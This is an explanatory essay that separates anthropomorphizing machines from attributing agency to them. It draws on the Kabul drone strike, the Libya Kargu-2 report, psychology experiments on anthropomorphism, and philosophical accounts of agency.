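# Anthropomorphizing a machine and attributing agency to it: two different acts with different effects

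## Where the distinction comes from

To anthropomorphize a machine is to attribute distinctively human qualities to it, such as feelings, a personality or a self. People do this when they name a car or thank a chatbot. To attribute agency to a machine is to treat it as the source of its own actions, as a journalist does when writing that an algorithm turned down a loan. Both acts are often called anthropomorphism, and they often occur together, but the first concerns what kind of thing the machine is and the second concerns where its actions come from. Attributing agency therefore bears on control and responsibility. Control is the ability of identifiable people to set, steer, stop or correct what a machine does, and responsibility is the position of someone who must answer for an outcome.

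A U.S. drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows the difference. Three days after an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members, a missile from the drone hit a white Toyota Corolla, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The Air Force inspector general, Lt. Gen. Sami Said, interviewed 29 people about the strike, including 22 who had taken part in it. He found that the strike cell in Qatar that ran the operation had made a series of assumptions over eight hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. When its members saw a computer bag change hands, they remembered that the airport attack had involved one. The crews who operated the aircraft could pass on context only through a secure chat. Said attributed the error to "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns" in a summary quoted by The Intercept (2021).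 Gen. Kenneth McKenzie, the commander over the whole operation, apologized and called himself "fully responsible", according to the U.S. Department of War.

Suppose two people describe this strike to someone who has heard nothing about it. One says a drone called D-Ron, bored and bad-tempered after a day of circling, lost patience with a white Toyota. The other says the drone tracked the car for eight hours, assessed it as a threat and decided to fire.

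D-Ron is borrowed from *Texts from Drone*, a satirical blog in which a drone answers messages from Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton in slang and with violent glee. Anthony Bucci and Jayel Aheram invented him for the blog in 2012. Greene (2015) points out in *Drone Vision* that the real Reaper aircraft cannot feel, choose a target or pull the trigger on its own, and that nobody believes drones send text messages. A listener who took D-Ron at face value would badly misunderstand the machine, but the story is so plainly absurd that hardly anyone would take it that way.

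The other version mentions no feelings and could pass for a line in an incident report, but it is wrong about who did what. People in Qatar assessed the car as a threat, and people ordered the strike. A listener who hears only that the drone decided might reasonably want engineers to repair its targeting software. Said instead recommended a procedure against confirmation bias, better sharing of information between the strike cell and its supporting teams, and a better check for civilians.

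The comparison is slightly imperfect because D-Ron also fires on his own initiative. Greene notes that the blog stresses his independence from the people who pick his targets. So the bad-tempered drone has human qualities and agency, while the drone said to have decided has only agency. Both descriptions leave out the strike cell, but only the joke is obviously false.

### Wanenchak's essay

The distinction in this form comes from a short essay that Sarah Wanenchak, a science fiction writer, published in October 2013 on Cyborgology, a technology blog at The Society Pages. She was partly examining a habit of her own. In September she had written *AIs of the world, unite!* (2013) for the same site, about what Apple's voice assistant Siri might want. In her mid-October post there about a drone conference in New York, *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (2013), she wrote that a drone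 "wants only to watch" and also that people think of drones as "divorced from human agency". She had similarly observed in her March post there, *Drone Fiction* (2013), that people often imagine the drone without its operator, as a thing with a "mysterious agency" of its own. Others were talking about drones in much the same way. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on remote warfare, described a NOVA television documentary whose narrator wondered about a time when machines would "fly, think, and even kill on their own".

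Wanenchak opens by claiming that anthropomorphizing a machine blurs or erases the line between human and machine. Her examples come partly from her own life: as a child she gave everything a name and a personality, and in high school she named every portable CD player she owned. She also mentions qualities that designers add to make a product easier to use, such as Siri's voice. But a teenager who names a CD player rarely doubts that it is a machine, and Wanenchak offers no evidence on whether naming things changes where people believe the line lies.

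She next says that imagining a machine's agency removes human control of it, "literally or figuratively". She adds that agency is a crucial component of anthropomorphizing, but that a thing can have agency without humanity. The whole distinction rests on this claim, which she makes in two sentences. D-Ron fits the claim well enough, since his moods lead to actions. The CD player fits it badly, because giving it a name and a personality does not obviously give it agency.

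Wanenchak then argues that attributing agency to a machine without humanity "all too often" obscures, while blurring the line between human and machine can reveal. She illustrates this with Commander Data, the *Star Trek* android who longs to be human. Data is a comforting figure because his wish leaves humanity at the top. Giving machines human aspects can do the opposite and expose as a lie the idea that there was ever a pure, fully human humanity. Here she refers to Donna Haraway, the theorist of the cyborg, who attacked the boundary between organism and machine. Wanenchak also takes from the conference the suggestion that things lie on a spectrum between human and machine and can move along it in either direction.

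This argument is weak. People's ability to blur a line shows that they can think of it as blurred, not that there was no firm line. People once blurred the line between whales and fish, too. Greene defends playful anthropomorphism on other grounds. Asking what D-Ron needs to work leads a reader to the satellites, bases, analysts and contractors behind a strike. This also reveals something, but it reveals an organization, whereas Wanenchak had in mind the idea of the human.

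She uses drones to illustrate the obscuring side. They are not really "unmanned", she writes, and most of them are "not (yet) autonomous". People design, build, program and operate them, in many cases more than a hundred people, and she argues that granting a drone full agency hides those people and the visible part of their responsibility. "Unmanned" was still in official use eight years later, when Maj. Gen. Hank Taylor announced the Kabul strike as "an unmanned, over-the-horizon airstrike", according to a CNN transcript (2021). But Taylor also said that U.S. military forces had conducted the strike, and "unmanned" is the ordinary military word for an aircraft with nobody on board, so the word alone need not hide anyone.

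Wanenchak's evidence is only partly relevant to her claim that talk about a machine hides the killers from everyone else. She cites the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman on technical efficiency in the Holocaust, and studies of aerial bombing in which emotional trauma varies with height. Both concern the distance that technology puts between killers and the people they kill. Even the point about distance is shaky for drones. In *Drone Fiction* she had mentioned pilots who felt more connected to the people they watched, and in the October essay she concedes that with drones "things aren't that simple".

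She also qualifies the contrast. In her account, talk of a drone's agency obscures a fact about the drone, but it also reveals that some part of us wants to leave out human responsibility.

Wanenchak judges anthropomorphizing to be the "less malignant" of the two kinds of storytelling. She calls this obvious and does not say how she weighs the harms. She is fond of both kinds and thinks both deserve attention. In her brief blog essay, she asserts much more than she argues, so all her claims need independent support, though not of the same kind. Whether agency is part of anthropomorphizing is largely a matter of analysis, but an experiment can test whether people blame a commander less after hearing that the drone decided.

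### Attributing a quality and having it

The phrase "literally or figuratively" covers two different ways of removing human control. An engineer removes it literally by building a weapon that picks its own targets after launch. A speaker removes it figuratively by describing a machine without mentioning the people who still operate it, which changes what the audience hears about the machine but not the machine itself.

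This rests on a distinction between attributing a quality to a machine and the machine having that quality. We can study attribution by looking at what people say, believe and expect, but to establish whether the machine has the quality, we have to look at how it works and who directs it. The two questions are easy to confuse. In a comment on the September post about Siri at The Society Pages, a reader objected that Siri wants nothing that it "hasn't been programmed to want". That objection is about what Siri has, so it doesn't address what Wanenchak was exploring, which was what people attribute to Siri.

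A case from Libya shows how hard it can be to establish whether a machine has agency. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting near Tripoli a year earlier. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down retreating troops and convoys, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened with a drone that can select and engage targets "on its own", and added "if confirmed" a line later. The Independent's headline, *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*, went further.

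The panel never said outright that machines had attacked people without supervision. The journalist James Vincent points this out in an analysis that Rešlová presents alongside the panel's text in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the Red Cross. The panel described a mix of weapons, and an operator can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer whom Vincent interviewed, added that the skirmish involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it even harder to trace any casualty to one system. A witness would not have helped much either, because a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", according to Zak Kallenborn, another expert.

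*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), makes the same point and adds that even taking a weapon apart may not show what it can do. If the quadcopters only locked on to targets through their cameras, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles than to strongly autonomous weapons. Whatever they did in flight, people had programmed them for the mission, which UNIDIR counts as a form of human control. The phrase "without being instructed" therefore looks wrong on any reading, because somebody had given the instruction even if, without a data link, nobody was steering at that moment.

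So the same attribution can be false of the drone over Kabul and partly true of one over Libya. In *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (Blog of the APA, 2024), the philosopher Ali Hasan argues that anthropomorphism is biased only when it departs systematically from accuracy or from the available evidence. Someone who believes that a robot has a face may be right. His test also applies to agency, where a belief can be accurate but unsupported. A person who was certain in 2021 that the Kargu-2 had attacked unsupervised did not have enough evidence for that certainty, even if the belief later turns out to be true.

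### Meaning it and speaking as if

Hasan also distinguishes literal attribution, the sincere belief that a machine has a quality, from as-if attribution, which is speaking as though it does without believing it. He admits to swearing at household appliances as though they were malicious or incompetent agents, though he doesn't believe they are. D-Ron is a deliberate case of as-if attribution. Hasan allows that speaking this way may change how people treat a machine, but he expects the change to be very limited compared with the effect of a literal belief. This is plausible for household appliances, but he offers no measurements.

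Many people fall between the two. Hasan imagines a friend, Kareem, who is impressed by ChatGPT and says he does not believe it is conscious or really understands, though "it sure seems like it does". Kareem still finds it hard to avoid saying that it knows, infers or interprets. He might say he doesn't mean these words literally, but then it is unclear what he does mean. Hasan suspects that people like Kareem often take the system to have states that work much like understanding, without being the real thing, and that they trust its answers accordingly. If so, their anthropomorphism is more than a figure of speech. Whether it is also a mistake depends on the machine, and Hasan was judging the ChatGPT of 2024. A researcher who asked only about consciousness would record Kareem as someone who does not anthropomorphize at all.

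When a speaker attributes agency to a machine, their attitude may matter less. A press officer can say that the drone decided to fire without believing it, perhaps just because that is the shortest way to put it. The audience still hears nothing about the people in a strike cell in Qatar. Such talk could therefore hide the people involved without anyone holding a false belief about the machine, and a survey of beliefs about drones would not detect it.

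## What it is to give a machine human qualities

Whether Kareem anthropomorphizes ChatGPT depends partly on which qualities count as human. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 studies of chatbots mostly treated anthropomorphism as an attribution but measured it in very different ways. A broad definition includes any human characteristic, such as a face or a voice, while a narrow one includes only a humanlike mind that thinks and feels.

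Two definitions of anthropomorphism come largely from the same psychologists. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) described a tendency to imbue nonhuman agents with "humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions, or emotions", and "characteristics" could cover almost anything. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), again including Epley and Cacioppo, needed something they could measure, so they counted only the attribution of a humanlike mind, which they argued is what people think sets humans apart. Hope and guilt, for instance, require some awareness of oneself and of the future. The paper also cites John Locke, who defined a person as a being with reason and reflection that can consider itself the same thinking being at different times. By this standard, someone who calls a computer sluggish has not anthropomorphized it, because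 sluggishness is not uniquely human.

Under the broad definition, anyone who sees a robot as having a face anthropomorphizes it. Under the narrow one, they do so only if they also suppose that the robot has a mind. The narrow definition seems better here, because the robot does have a face, and noticing it is no more a projection than noticing its wheels. Hearing Siri's voice as human is not a projection either, because Apple designed it to sound that way.

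A named car is a less clear case. People also name boats and hurricanes, so a name is barely a human quality, and calling a car Doris only loosely meets even the broad definition. If the driver believes that Doris sulks on cold mornings, that meets both definitions. NASA staff have run a Twitter account in the voice of the Mars rover Curiosity, writing as "I". This gave the rover a personality, which meets the broad definition. The narrow one requires someone to have believed that the rover had thoughts, and probably few followers did.

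When a chatbot produces the sentence "I feel sad to hear that", the claim about feelings comes from the machine, so the sentence alone doesn't show whether anyone has anthropomorphized the chatbot. A user who reads it as a stock phrase has attributed no feeling to the chatbot, but one who replies that it mustn't be sad on her account may have done so.

### The cue and the attribution

The chatbot's sentence is a humanlike cue, a feature of design or wording that invites people to anthropomorphize. The attribution is the conclusion the user draws from it. Researchers often use "anthropomorphism" for both, so the word can refer to a robot's detailed face or to a person's belief that the robot is lonely.

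Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, illustrate the difference with a robot that has two eyes on the front of its head and moves away when a person approaches. One observer might conclude that it is frightened, another that it is politely making room. Someone who knows robot design might infer that the eyes don't help the robot see and are there to make people comfortable. All three see the same robot, but the first two attribute different human qualities to it, and the expert may attribute none. The designer may attribute none either, while counting on other people to do so.

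People attribute intentions and personalities to ordinary computers that nobody designed to seem human, while some robots have humanlike cues that do not prompt such attributions. Phillips and de Visser also describe cases where a machine neither has a humanlike design nor strikes people as human. Their example is Sony's robot dog Aibo, which people often treat as a pet in need of training. The example is odd because these people still attribute a good deal to Aibo, though the qualities they attribute are a dog's. But it does show that people can see a nonhuman mind in a machine.

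Not every humanlike feature of a design is a cue. Phillips and de Visser count reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as humanlike because theories of human learning inspired it. But someone watching a robot would have no way of knowing that it learns this way.

In chatbots most of the cues are verbal. Ferrario and colleagues list first-person pronouns, phrases such as "I think" and "I feel", emojis and names. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the effect of such language to seeing a face in a cloud, and call it "linguistic pareidolia". Coherent text that refers to its own author gives a strong impression of a mind, which can be much stronger than the evidence for one. They add that this does not make every psychological attribution to an AI system mistaken.

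Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, define anthropomorphism as a "reciprocal phenomenon" in which designers embed humanlike cues and users attribute human qualities in response. This suits their purpose, which is to help designers choose how humanlike a system should be. But it fits the named car badly, because the car's designers may not have given the driver any cue to respond to. Xiao and colleagues allow for cues that designers build in by accident, but if every feature that somebody responds to counts as an accidental cue, the word "cue" explains very little.

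The joint definition also makes it awkward to ask how well cues work. Ferrario and colleagues summarize a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein of experiments on text chatbots. Humanlike cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, which included attitudes, rapport and behavior, and the effect varied with the type of cue and the task. So cues seem to encourage a social response but don't guarantee it.

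Questionnaires can also conflate the two. Phillips and de Visser note that the Godspeed questionnaire, a widely used set of robot rating scales, measures anthropomorphism partly with items about humanlike appearance. A robot could therefore score higher with a more humanlike face, even if people's views of its mind stayed the same.

### Which human qualities bring in agency

Xiao and colleagues sort cues into perceptual (such as an avatar), linguistic (such as "I"), behavioral (such as planning a trip), and cognitive (such as apparent self-correction). The qualities people attribute need slightly different categories, because a single cue such as "I feel" can suggest both a feeling and a self that has it. The table divides these qualities into five kinds and marks those where attributing the quality also means treating the machine as the source of its own actions.

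| Human quality | Examples | Does it bring in agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A face, hands, a human-sounding voice | No |
| Social manner | Politeness, humor, a friendly tone | Barely; a recorded greeting can be polite |
| Feeling | Pain, boredom, affection | Only if the feeling is supposed to move the machine to act |
| Reasoning | Understanding, inferring, deciding | Deciding does; working something out does not |
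| Selfhood | A point of view, a personality, a will | A will does; a point of view does not |

Feeling is the easiest quality to get wrong. A child who thinks a doll hurts when it falls has attributed pain to something that does nothing. D-Ron's impatience is different because it is supposed to explain why he fires. A similar distinction applies to reasoning. A driver can believe that her navigation system understands the traffic while she drives and chooses the route herself. If she says that the system decided to take her through the town center, she is treating it as the source of the detour.

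Under Locke's definition, a being could be a person by recognizing itself as the same thinking thing from one day to the next, even if it never acted. The phrase "a mind of its own" means nearly the opposite, because it is about behavior. People who say it of a shopping cart that pulls to the left mean that the cart doesn't go where they push it.

A machine's form can lead people to attribute agency to it, even though form itself involves no agency. Phillips and de Visser cite research in which people attributed feelings, social understanding and a sense of right and wrong to robots from their faces alone. Whether people thought a robot could act physically on the world depended more on its body and limbs. Phillips and de Visser suggest that a hospital might want robots with fewer facial cues, so that patients don't mistake them for autonomous moral decision-makers.

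Some evidence also suggests that people don't attribute a humanlike mind as a whole, and that their attributions of thought and emotion can vary separately. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Spatola and colleagues in which participants watched examples of people interacting with robots and judged how plausible various interpretations were. Among East Asian participants, animistic beliefs (roughly, that objects can have life or spirit) made them readier to attribute thought to the robots but not emotion. Among Western participants, such beliefs made them readier to attribute emotion but not thought. The study doesn't show that people separate feeling from agency, because it concerned thought in general rather than decisions.

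### Why people do it

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory to explain when people anthropomorphize. The first factor is knowledge. People who meet an unfamiliar machine have to guess what is going on inside it, and they guess from what they already know. They know best what it is like to be themselves, and next best what other people are like. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review about children and voice assistants, calls these egocentric and homocentric knowledge.

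People's knowledge of humans comes to mind more readily when a machine looks or moves like a person, so a face or a voice can work as a cue. Whether they keep relying on that knowledge depends on what else they know. Waytz and colleagues point out that young children learn about themselves before they learn much about other things, and that they anthropomorphize more than adults do. The tendency weakens as people learn from experience or from their culture how nonhuman things differ from them.

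A person also needs a reason to draw on this knowledge, and the theory includes two motives. One is the wish to understand, predict and control her surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Thinking about minds can help with this. The psychologist Fritz Heider, with Marianne Simmel, showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. Heider later wrote that the film was "a chaos of juxtaposed items" when seen as mere movement, but fell into order once viewers interpreted the movements as the result of motives and sentiments.

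The other motive is the wish for company, called sociality motivation. Waytz and colleagues cite earlier findings that chronically lonely people anthropomorphize pets and gadgets more than others do. In experiments, people who were made to feel lonely described their pets as more humanlike. The theory as a whole implies that a machine should seem most human when it behaves unpredictably and its user is lonely and knows little about machines.

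The wish to predict doesn't always lead to anthropomorphizing, though. Waytz and colleagues say in a footnote that people may make sense of a thing in another way if it brings a more applicable concept to mind. A technician wants to control a jammed printer as much as anyone does, but she can look up the error code instead of anthropomorphizing the printer.

### Unpredictable gadgets

Waytz and colleagues tested the effect of the wish to predict by asking 32 people, mostly of student age, to evaluate 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, a furry alarm clock that makes it hard to keep pressing snooze. In the predictable version of its description, the owner could program what Clocky did when she pressed snooze, either run away or jump on top of her. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other. Each participant read unpredictable descriptions of half the gadgets and predictable descriptions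 of the rest. The halves were swapped for a second group, so differences between the gadgets could not explain the result.

Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much each gadget appeared to have a mind of its own, have "intentions, free will, consciousness", and experience emotions. They were told to take the questions literally. Ratings averaged 2.02 for the unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for the predictable ones, a statistically significant difference (p = .002). Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't simply giving higher ratings to gadgets they liked.

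The effect was small in absolute terms, as the two averages differ by a third of a point and both are close to 1, which meant "not at all". Waytz and colleagues report an effect size of d = 1.03, which would normally count as large, but dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings gives only about 0.3. Unpredictability shifted people's ratings fairly consistently without convincing them that alarm clocks have minds.

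It is also unclear what changed the ratings. The unpredictable descriptions made the gadgets seem harder to control as well as harder to predict. On the same 7-point scale, participants rated their ability to control the gadgets at 2.85 when the descriptions were unpredictable and 5.11 when they were predictable. This doesn't contradict the theory, which treats prediction and control as parts of one motive. But the predictable description, "You can program Clocky", mentions a person who determines what the clock does, and the unpredictable one doesn't. Some of the increase might come from leaving that person out, in which case it has as much to do with agency as with human likeness.

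The researchers worried that participants might be using "mind" as a metaphor despite the instructions, so they scanned the brains of 23 other people while they rated how much the gadgets had a mind of their own. The unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is involved in thinking about other people's minds. Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me* quotes Epley's conclusion that seeing a mind in such things "may not be mere metaphor". His caution is appropriate because the same region is also involved in processing rewards and prediction errors, as the researchers acknowledge. They found that its activity rose and fell with activity in other regions associated with thinking about minds, which strengthens their interpretation but doesn't establish what participants believed about the gadgets.

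Another experiment used a robot instead of written descriptions. At a Chicago museum, 55 visitors used a computer to ask the robot Asimo ten yes-or-no questions, without knowing that it answered at random. It said yes half the time to some visitors, yes eight times out of ten to others, and no eight times out of ten to the rest. Visitors attributed the most human qualities to the robot when its answers were evenly split, with an average rating of 1.87 on a 5-point scale, compared with 1.57 when it mostly said yes and 1.26 when it mostly said no. Only the difference between the evenly split and mostly-no answers was significant on its own. The result is consistent with the earlier ones, but a robot that nearly always says no might seem less human for other reasons.

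### Prediction and company

People who want to predict a machine may need to attribute different qualities to it than people who want company from it. Thinking of Clocky as trying to escape helps someone catch the clock before it gets under the bed, but thinking of it as lonely or ashamed doesn't. To predict a machine, it is often enough to treat it as having a goal and pursuing it. Neither is distinctively human, since a cat stalking a bird does both. A heat-seeking missile is easy to describe as wanting something, but it doesn't provide company. Someone who wants company needs a machine that seems able to like her, or at least to notice whether she is there.

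If this is right, the first motive could lead people to attribute agency alone, while the second would push them toward seeing the machine as humanlike. The theory doesn't make this distinction, and the gadget experiment can't test it because Waytz and colleagues averaged all their items into one score, combining free will and intentions with emotions. Research on mind perception separates the capacity to plan and decide from the capacity to feel, so unpredictable gadgets may have seemed more willful without seeming any more emotional.

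An earlier experiment by Barrett and Johnson comes closer. People who could not control a set of moving marbles attributed more intentional agency to them than people who could. But the experimenters measured this by counting words in participants' descriptions, and Waytz and colleagues object that people without control may just have had more to say about the marbles.

The gadget ratings also suggest that anthropomorphizing a machine and attributing agency to it may not be fully separate. The items in the score were closely correlated, so participants who rated one of these qualities highly tended to rate the others highly too. A person may need to attribute only a goal to a machine to predict what it will do, but still attribute feelings to it as well.

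### Good manners toward computers

So far the evidence has come mostly from what people say about machines. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford began a line of research, known as "computers are social actors", on how people behave toward them. In a well-known experiment, a computer tutored participants, who then evaluated its performance. They rated it more favorably when the same computer asked for the evaluation than when a different computer did. In Ferrario and colleagues' summary, the general finding is that people routinely apply social norms to interfaces even when they know that the other party isn't human.

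This is a problem for anyone who wants to count behavior as anthropomorphizing. Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 79 percent of people said they scold their computers and 73 percent said they curse them. If cursing is enough, most computer users anthropomorphize. Answers to the literal questions suggest something much weaker. The gadgets' average ratings were near the bottom of the scale, and four of the 23 people in the brain scanner gave every gadget the lowest possible rating for having a mind of its own. Hasan, who swears at his appliances, would count as anthropomorphizing them if judged by his behavior, but not by his literal answers. The survey and the ratings covered different people and machines, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how much the method could affect who counts as anthropomorphizing.

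Some researchers use "anthropomorphism" for both a considered judgment that a machine is humanlike, which they call mindful, and an automatic social response, which they call mindless. Others use a separate term for the social response. Freire and colleagues mention research on "sociomorphing", the idea that people can respond socially to things they do not anthropomorphize. A separate term is clearer because politeness toward a computer may come from a belief about the computer or from a lifetime of being polite, and calling it anthropomorphism in either case hides the difference.

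Behavior can still be good evidence that someone attributes a quality to a machine when the behavior makes sense only if the machine has that quality. Thanking a chatbot may be a habit, but a user who stays up late talking to one so that it won't be lonely is treating it as something that can be lonely, whatever she would answer on a questionnaire. She might be playing along, as people do with D-Ron, but people who are only playing along don't usually give up sleep to do it.

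## What it is to treat a machine as acting on its own

Treating a machine as acting on its own can be a modest claim or a very strong one, depending on what "agency" means. Philosophers, engineers and sociologists use the word for quite different things.

### Four senses of agency

In the weakest sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change. A dictionary definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* covers any person or thing that acts upon another, which includes a cleaning agent. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) describes how the sociologist Bruno Latour and his followers counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, including hammers, baskets and door closers. A thermostat is an agent in this sense because it turns on the furnace, and so are a remotely piloted drone, a self-driving car, a company and a dog. Nearly every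 machine qualifies, so calling a machine an agent in this sense doesn't tell us whether a person is controlling it.

In a stronger sense, a thing acts on its own only if it pursues a goal, adjusting what it does to reach or keep some state. Another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places such activity between involuntary behavior and intentional action, with a spider as its example. A dog that runs around a fence to get a ball is pursuing a goal. So is a self-driving car that takes another street when its usual one is closed, or a company that cuts its prices to keep its customers. The thermostat barely qualifies, since it has one temperature to maintain and one way of maintaining it. A remotely piloted drone may hold its altitude by itself, but people supply the goals that matter, such as following a particular car.

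In the third sense, an agent chooses what to do without direction from others. A dog does this when it ignores its owner's call and chases a squirrel. A company usually does too, because the directors who make its decisions are part of the company. The car does so only in part, because it picks the lane and the street, but the passenger picked the destination and engineers determined how it trades speed against caution. The thermostat and the drone do not, because the householder sets the thermostat's temperature, and the crew and their commanders direct the drone.

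The strongest sense adds that the agent must answer for what it does. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* treats it as fairly uncontroversial that a moral agent is accountable for its behavior. Of the five examples, only the company clearly qualifies, since a court can fine it. After a crash involving a self-driving car, people argue about whether the person behind the wheel or the manufacturer should answer for it, but nobody suggests that the car should. The car fits what Brey (2014) calls a "moral factor", a part of a network of people and things that has moral implications. Something can be a moral factor without being a moral agent.

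| Example | Causes change | Pursues a goal | Chooses without direction | Must answer for what it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Remotely piloted drone | Yes | In small things, such as altitude | No | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Yes | The route, but not the destination | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Often | Not in court, though its owner may scold it |

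Either of the last two senses can apply without the other. A dog chooses for itself, but its owner pays for the damage. A wholly owned subsidiary may have to answer for its own contracts even if its parent company dictates every decision. So we would have to establish separately whether a machine acts without direction and whether it can or should take the blame.

A reader can take the journalist's sentence about an algorithm that turned down a loan in any of these senses. It is true if it means that the program's output led to the refusal. It may be true if it means that the program was pursuing a goal, such as keeping defaults low. It is probably false if it means that nobody at the bank had any say, because somebody there chose the program and decided to act on its scores.

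### Predicting a machine by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Taking this stance doesn't require first settling what goes on inside the thing. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can assume that it wants to win and knows her queen is undefended. She will then expect it to take the queen, and she'll usually be right, even if she has never seen its code.

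The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that Dennett's position is instrumentalist. On his view, it is appropriate to attribute mental states to a thing when doing so helps to predict it, and the thing counts as an agent under the same condition. This fits fairly well with how people talk about machines. They rarely say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, perhaps because "it comes on below 20 degrees" predicts the thermostat just as well. No rule that simple will predict a chess program's moves.

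Realists object that a useful description can still be false. A sailor can navigate well enough by treating the sun as if it went around the earth. Most defenders of the standard philosophical account of action hold that attributing a belief or a desire to a thing is correct only if it has the right internal states, with the right content. The chess player's success gives her a reason to keep making her assumption, but it doesn't show that the computer wants anything.

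Anyone on the ground could have predicted the movements of the drone over Kabul well by assuming that it wanted to follow the white Toyota, but only because the people directing it wanted to follow the Toyota. Successful predictions of this kind show that someone or something has the goal, but not whether it is the machine or the people directing it.

A defender of Dennett could reply that better predictions would settle this. If the drone had its own goal of following the car, it would have kept following after the crew lost interest, but the drone would have stopped. I think this reply succeeds, but it means the observer can no longer just watch the machine. She has to know what happens when people try to redirect it, which is a question about control.

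### Agents without minds

Others have looked for agency in how a system works, without requiring it to have beliefs or desires at all. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, gave three criteria:

- Interactivity is the ability to respond to a stimulus by changing state.
- Autonomy is the ability to change state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability is the ability to change the rules by which the system changes state.

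Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features chosen for observation. For example, a thermostat might turn up the heating at six every morning and adjust that time as it learns when the household gets up. To someone who observes only the display and the room, it changes state at six without any stimulus. An engineer who also observes the internal clock sees the thermostat respond to a clock signal. The same device can therefore be an agent at one level and not at another.

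Floridi and Sanders allow for what they call "mind-less morality". They treat morality as a threshold on what an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For a self-driving car, one threshold might be a minimum distance from cyclists. A car that passed too close would count as evil without having meant any harm or being responsible for it, because Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate an agent's morality from its responsibility. Their account also covers animals and organizations, so a dog or a company can be a moral agent.

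The criteria are harder to apply than they look. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca illustrates them with a self-driving car that learns of an obstacle and changes its route without telling the driver. He counts the car as autonomous because nobody told it to change the route. But news of an obstacle is a stimulus, so under the original definition the change shows interactivity rather than autonomy. It doesn't clearly show adaptability either, because the car's rule may always have been to take the quickest route. A car that became more cautious at junctions after several near misses would be a better example of adaptability.

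Figà-Talamanca raises a strong objection of his own by comparing AI systems to the arms of an octopus. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an arm fetches an object, its own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. He argues that an octopus arm meets all three criteria, but that the agent is the octopus, because the arm's movements make sense only as part of what the octopus is doing, such as bringing food to its mouth. In the same way, he argues, an AI system's behavior makes sense only in relation to the people who use it or the wider organization around it.

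But being part of a larger agent isn't enough to rule out agency. An accountant is part of a company and is still an agent. Unlike the arm, she has purposes of her own and can quit. The objection therefore depends on whether the machine has purposes of its own. Figà-Talamanca thinks that existing AI systems don't, because their goals come from programmers and, unlike even a bacterium, they don't act to keep themselves going. A car that drives to a gas station when it runs low on fuel is maintaining the car, he says, and it does so because someone programmed it to.

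The origin of a goal seems a poor test of agency by itself. Breeders and a shepherd gave a sheepdog its interest in moving sheep, but people still regard the dog as an agent. The dog may differ from the octopus's arm because it can pursue other things when the shepherd isn't there. Whether a machine could do this too depends partly on how it works, which the three criteria don't cover.

### Acting for a reason

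Most philosophers of action require more than this. On the standard conception, from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, something counts as an action only if it is intentional under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. She didn't know the burglar was there, but alerting him is still something she did, because she meant to turn on the light.

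In Davidson's early view, an action is intentional when the agent wants something and believes the action will bring it about, and this desire and belief cause the action in the right way. A thermostat doesn't act on this account, since nothing in it amounts to wanting a warm room. The people who carried out the Kabul strike intended to hit the white Toyota and didn't intend to kill an aid worker. On Davidson's account, killing him was still something they did, just as alerting the burglar was something the person at the light switch did. The drone had no intentions, so the killing was not its action under any description.

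Philosophers have usually seen the words "in the right way" as the theory's weak point. Suppose a waiter wants to drop a tray to startle a rude customer, and the thought makes him so nervous that the tray slips. His desire caused the crash, but he didn't drop the tray on purpose. The theory has to exclude such deviant causal chains, which isn't easy to do without assuming what the theory is meant to explain.

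For dogs and machines, a more pressing objection is that the account is too demanding. Davidson himself thought that only creatures with language have the relevant beliefs and desires, which would mean that a dog isn't acting even when it fetches a ball. This is hard to accept. Some defenders reply that the theory describes intentional agency, which is one central kind, and that there can be simpler kinds. This reply allows dogs to be agents, but it also means that a machine's lack of intentions wouldn't show that it had no agency.

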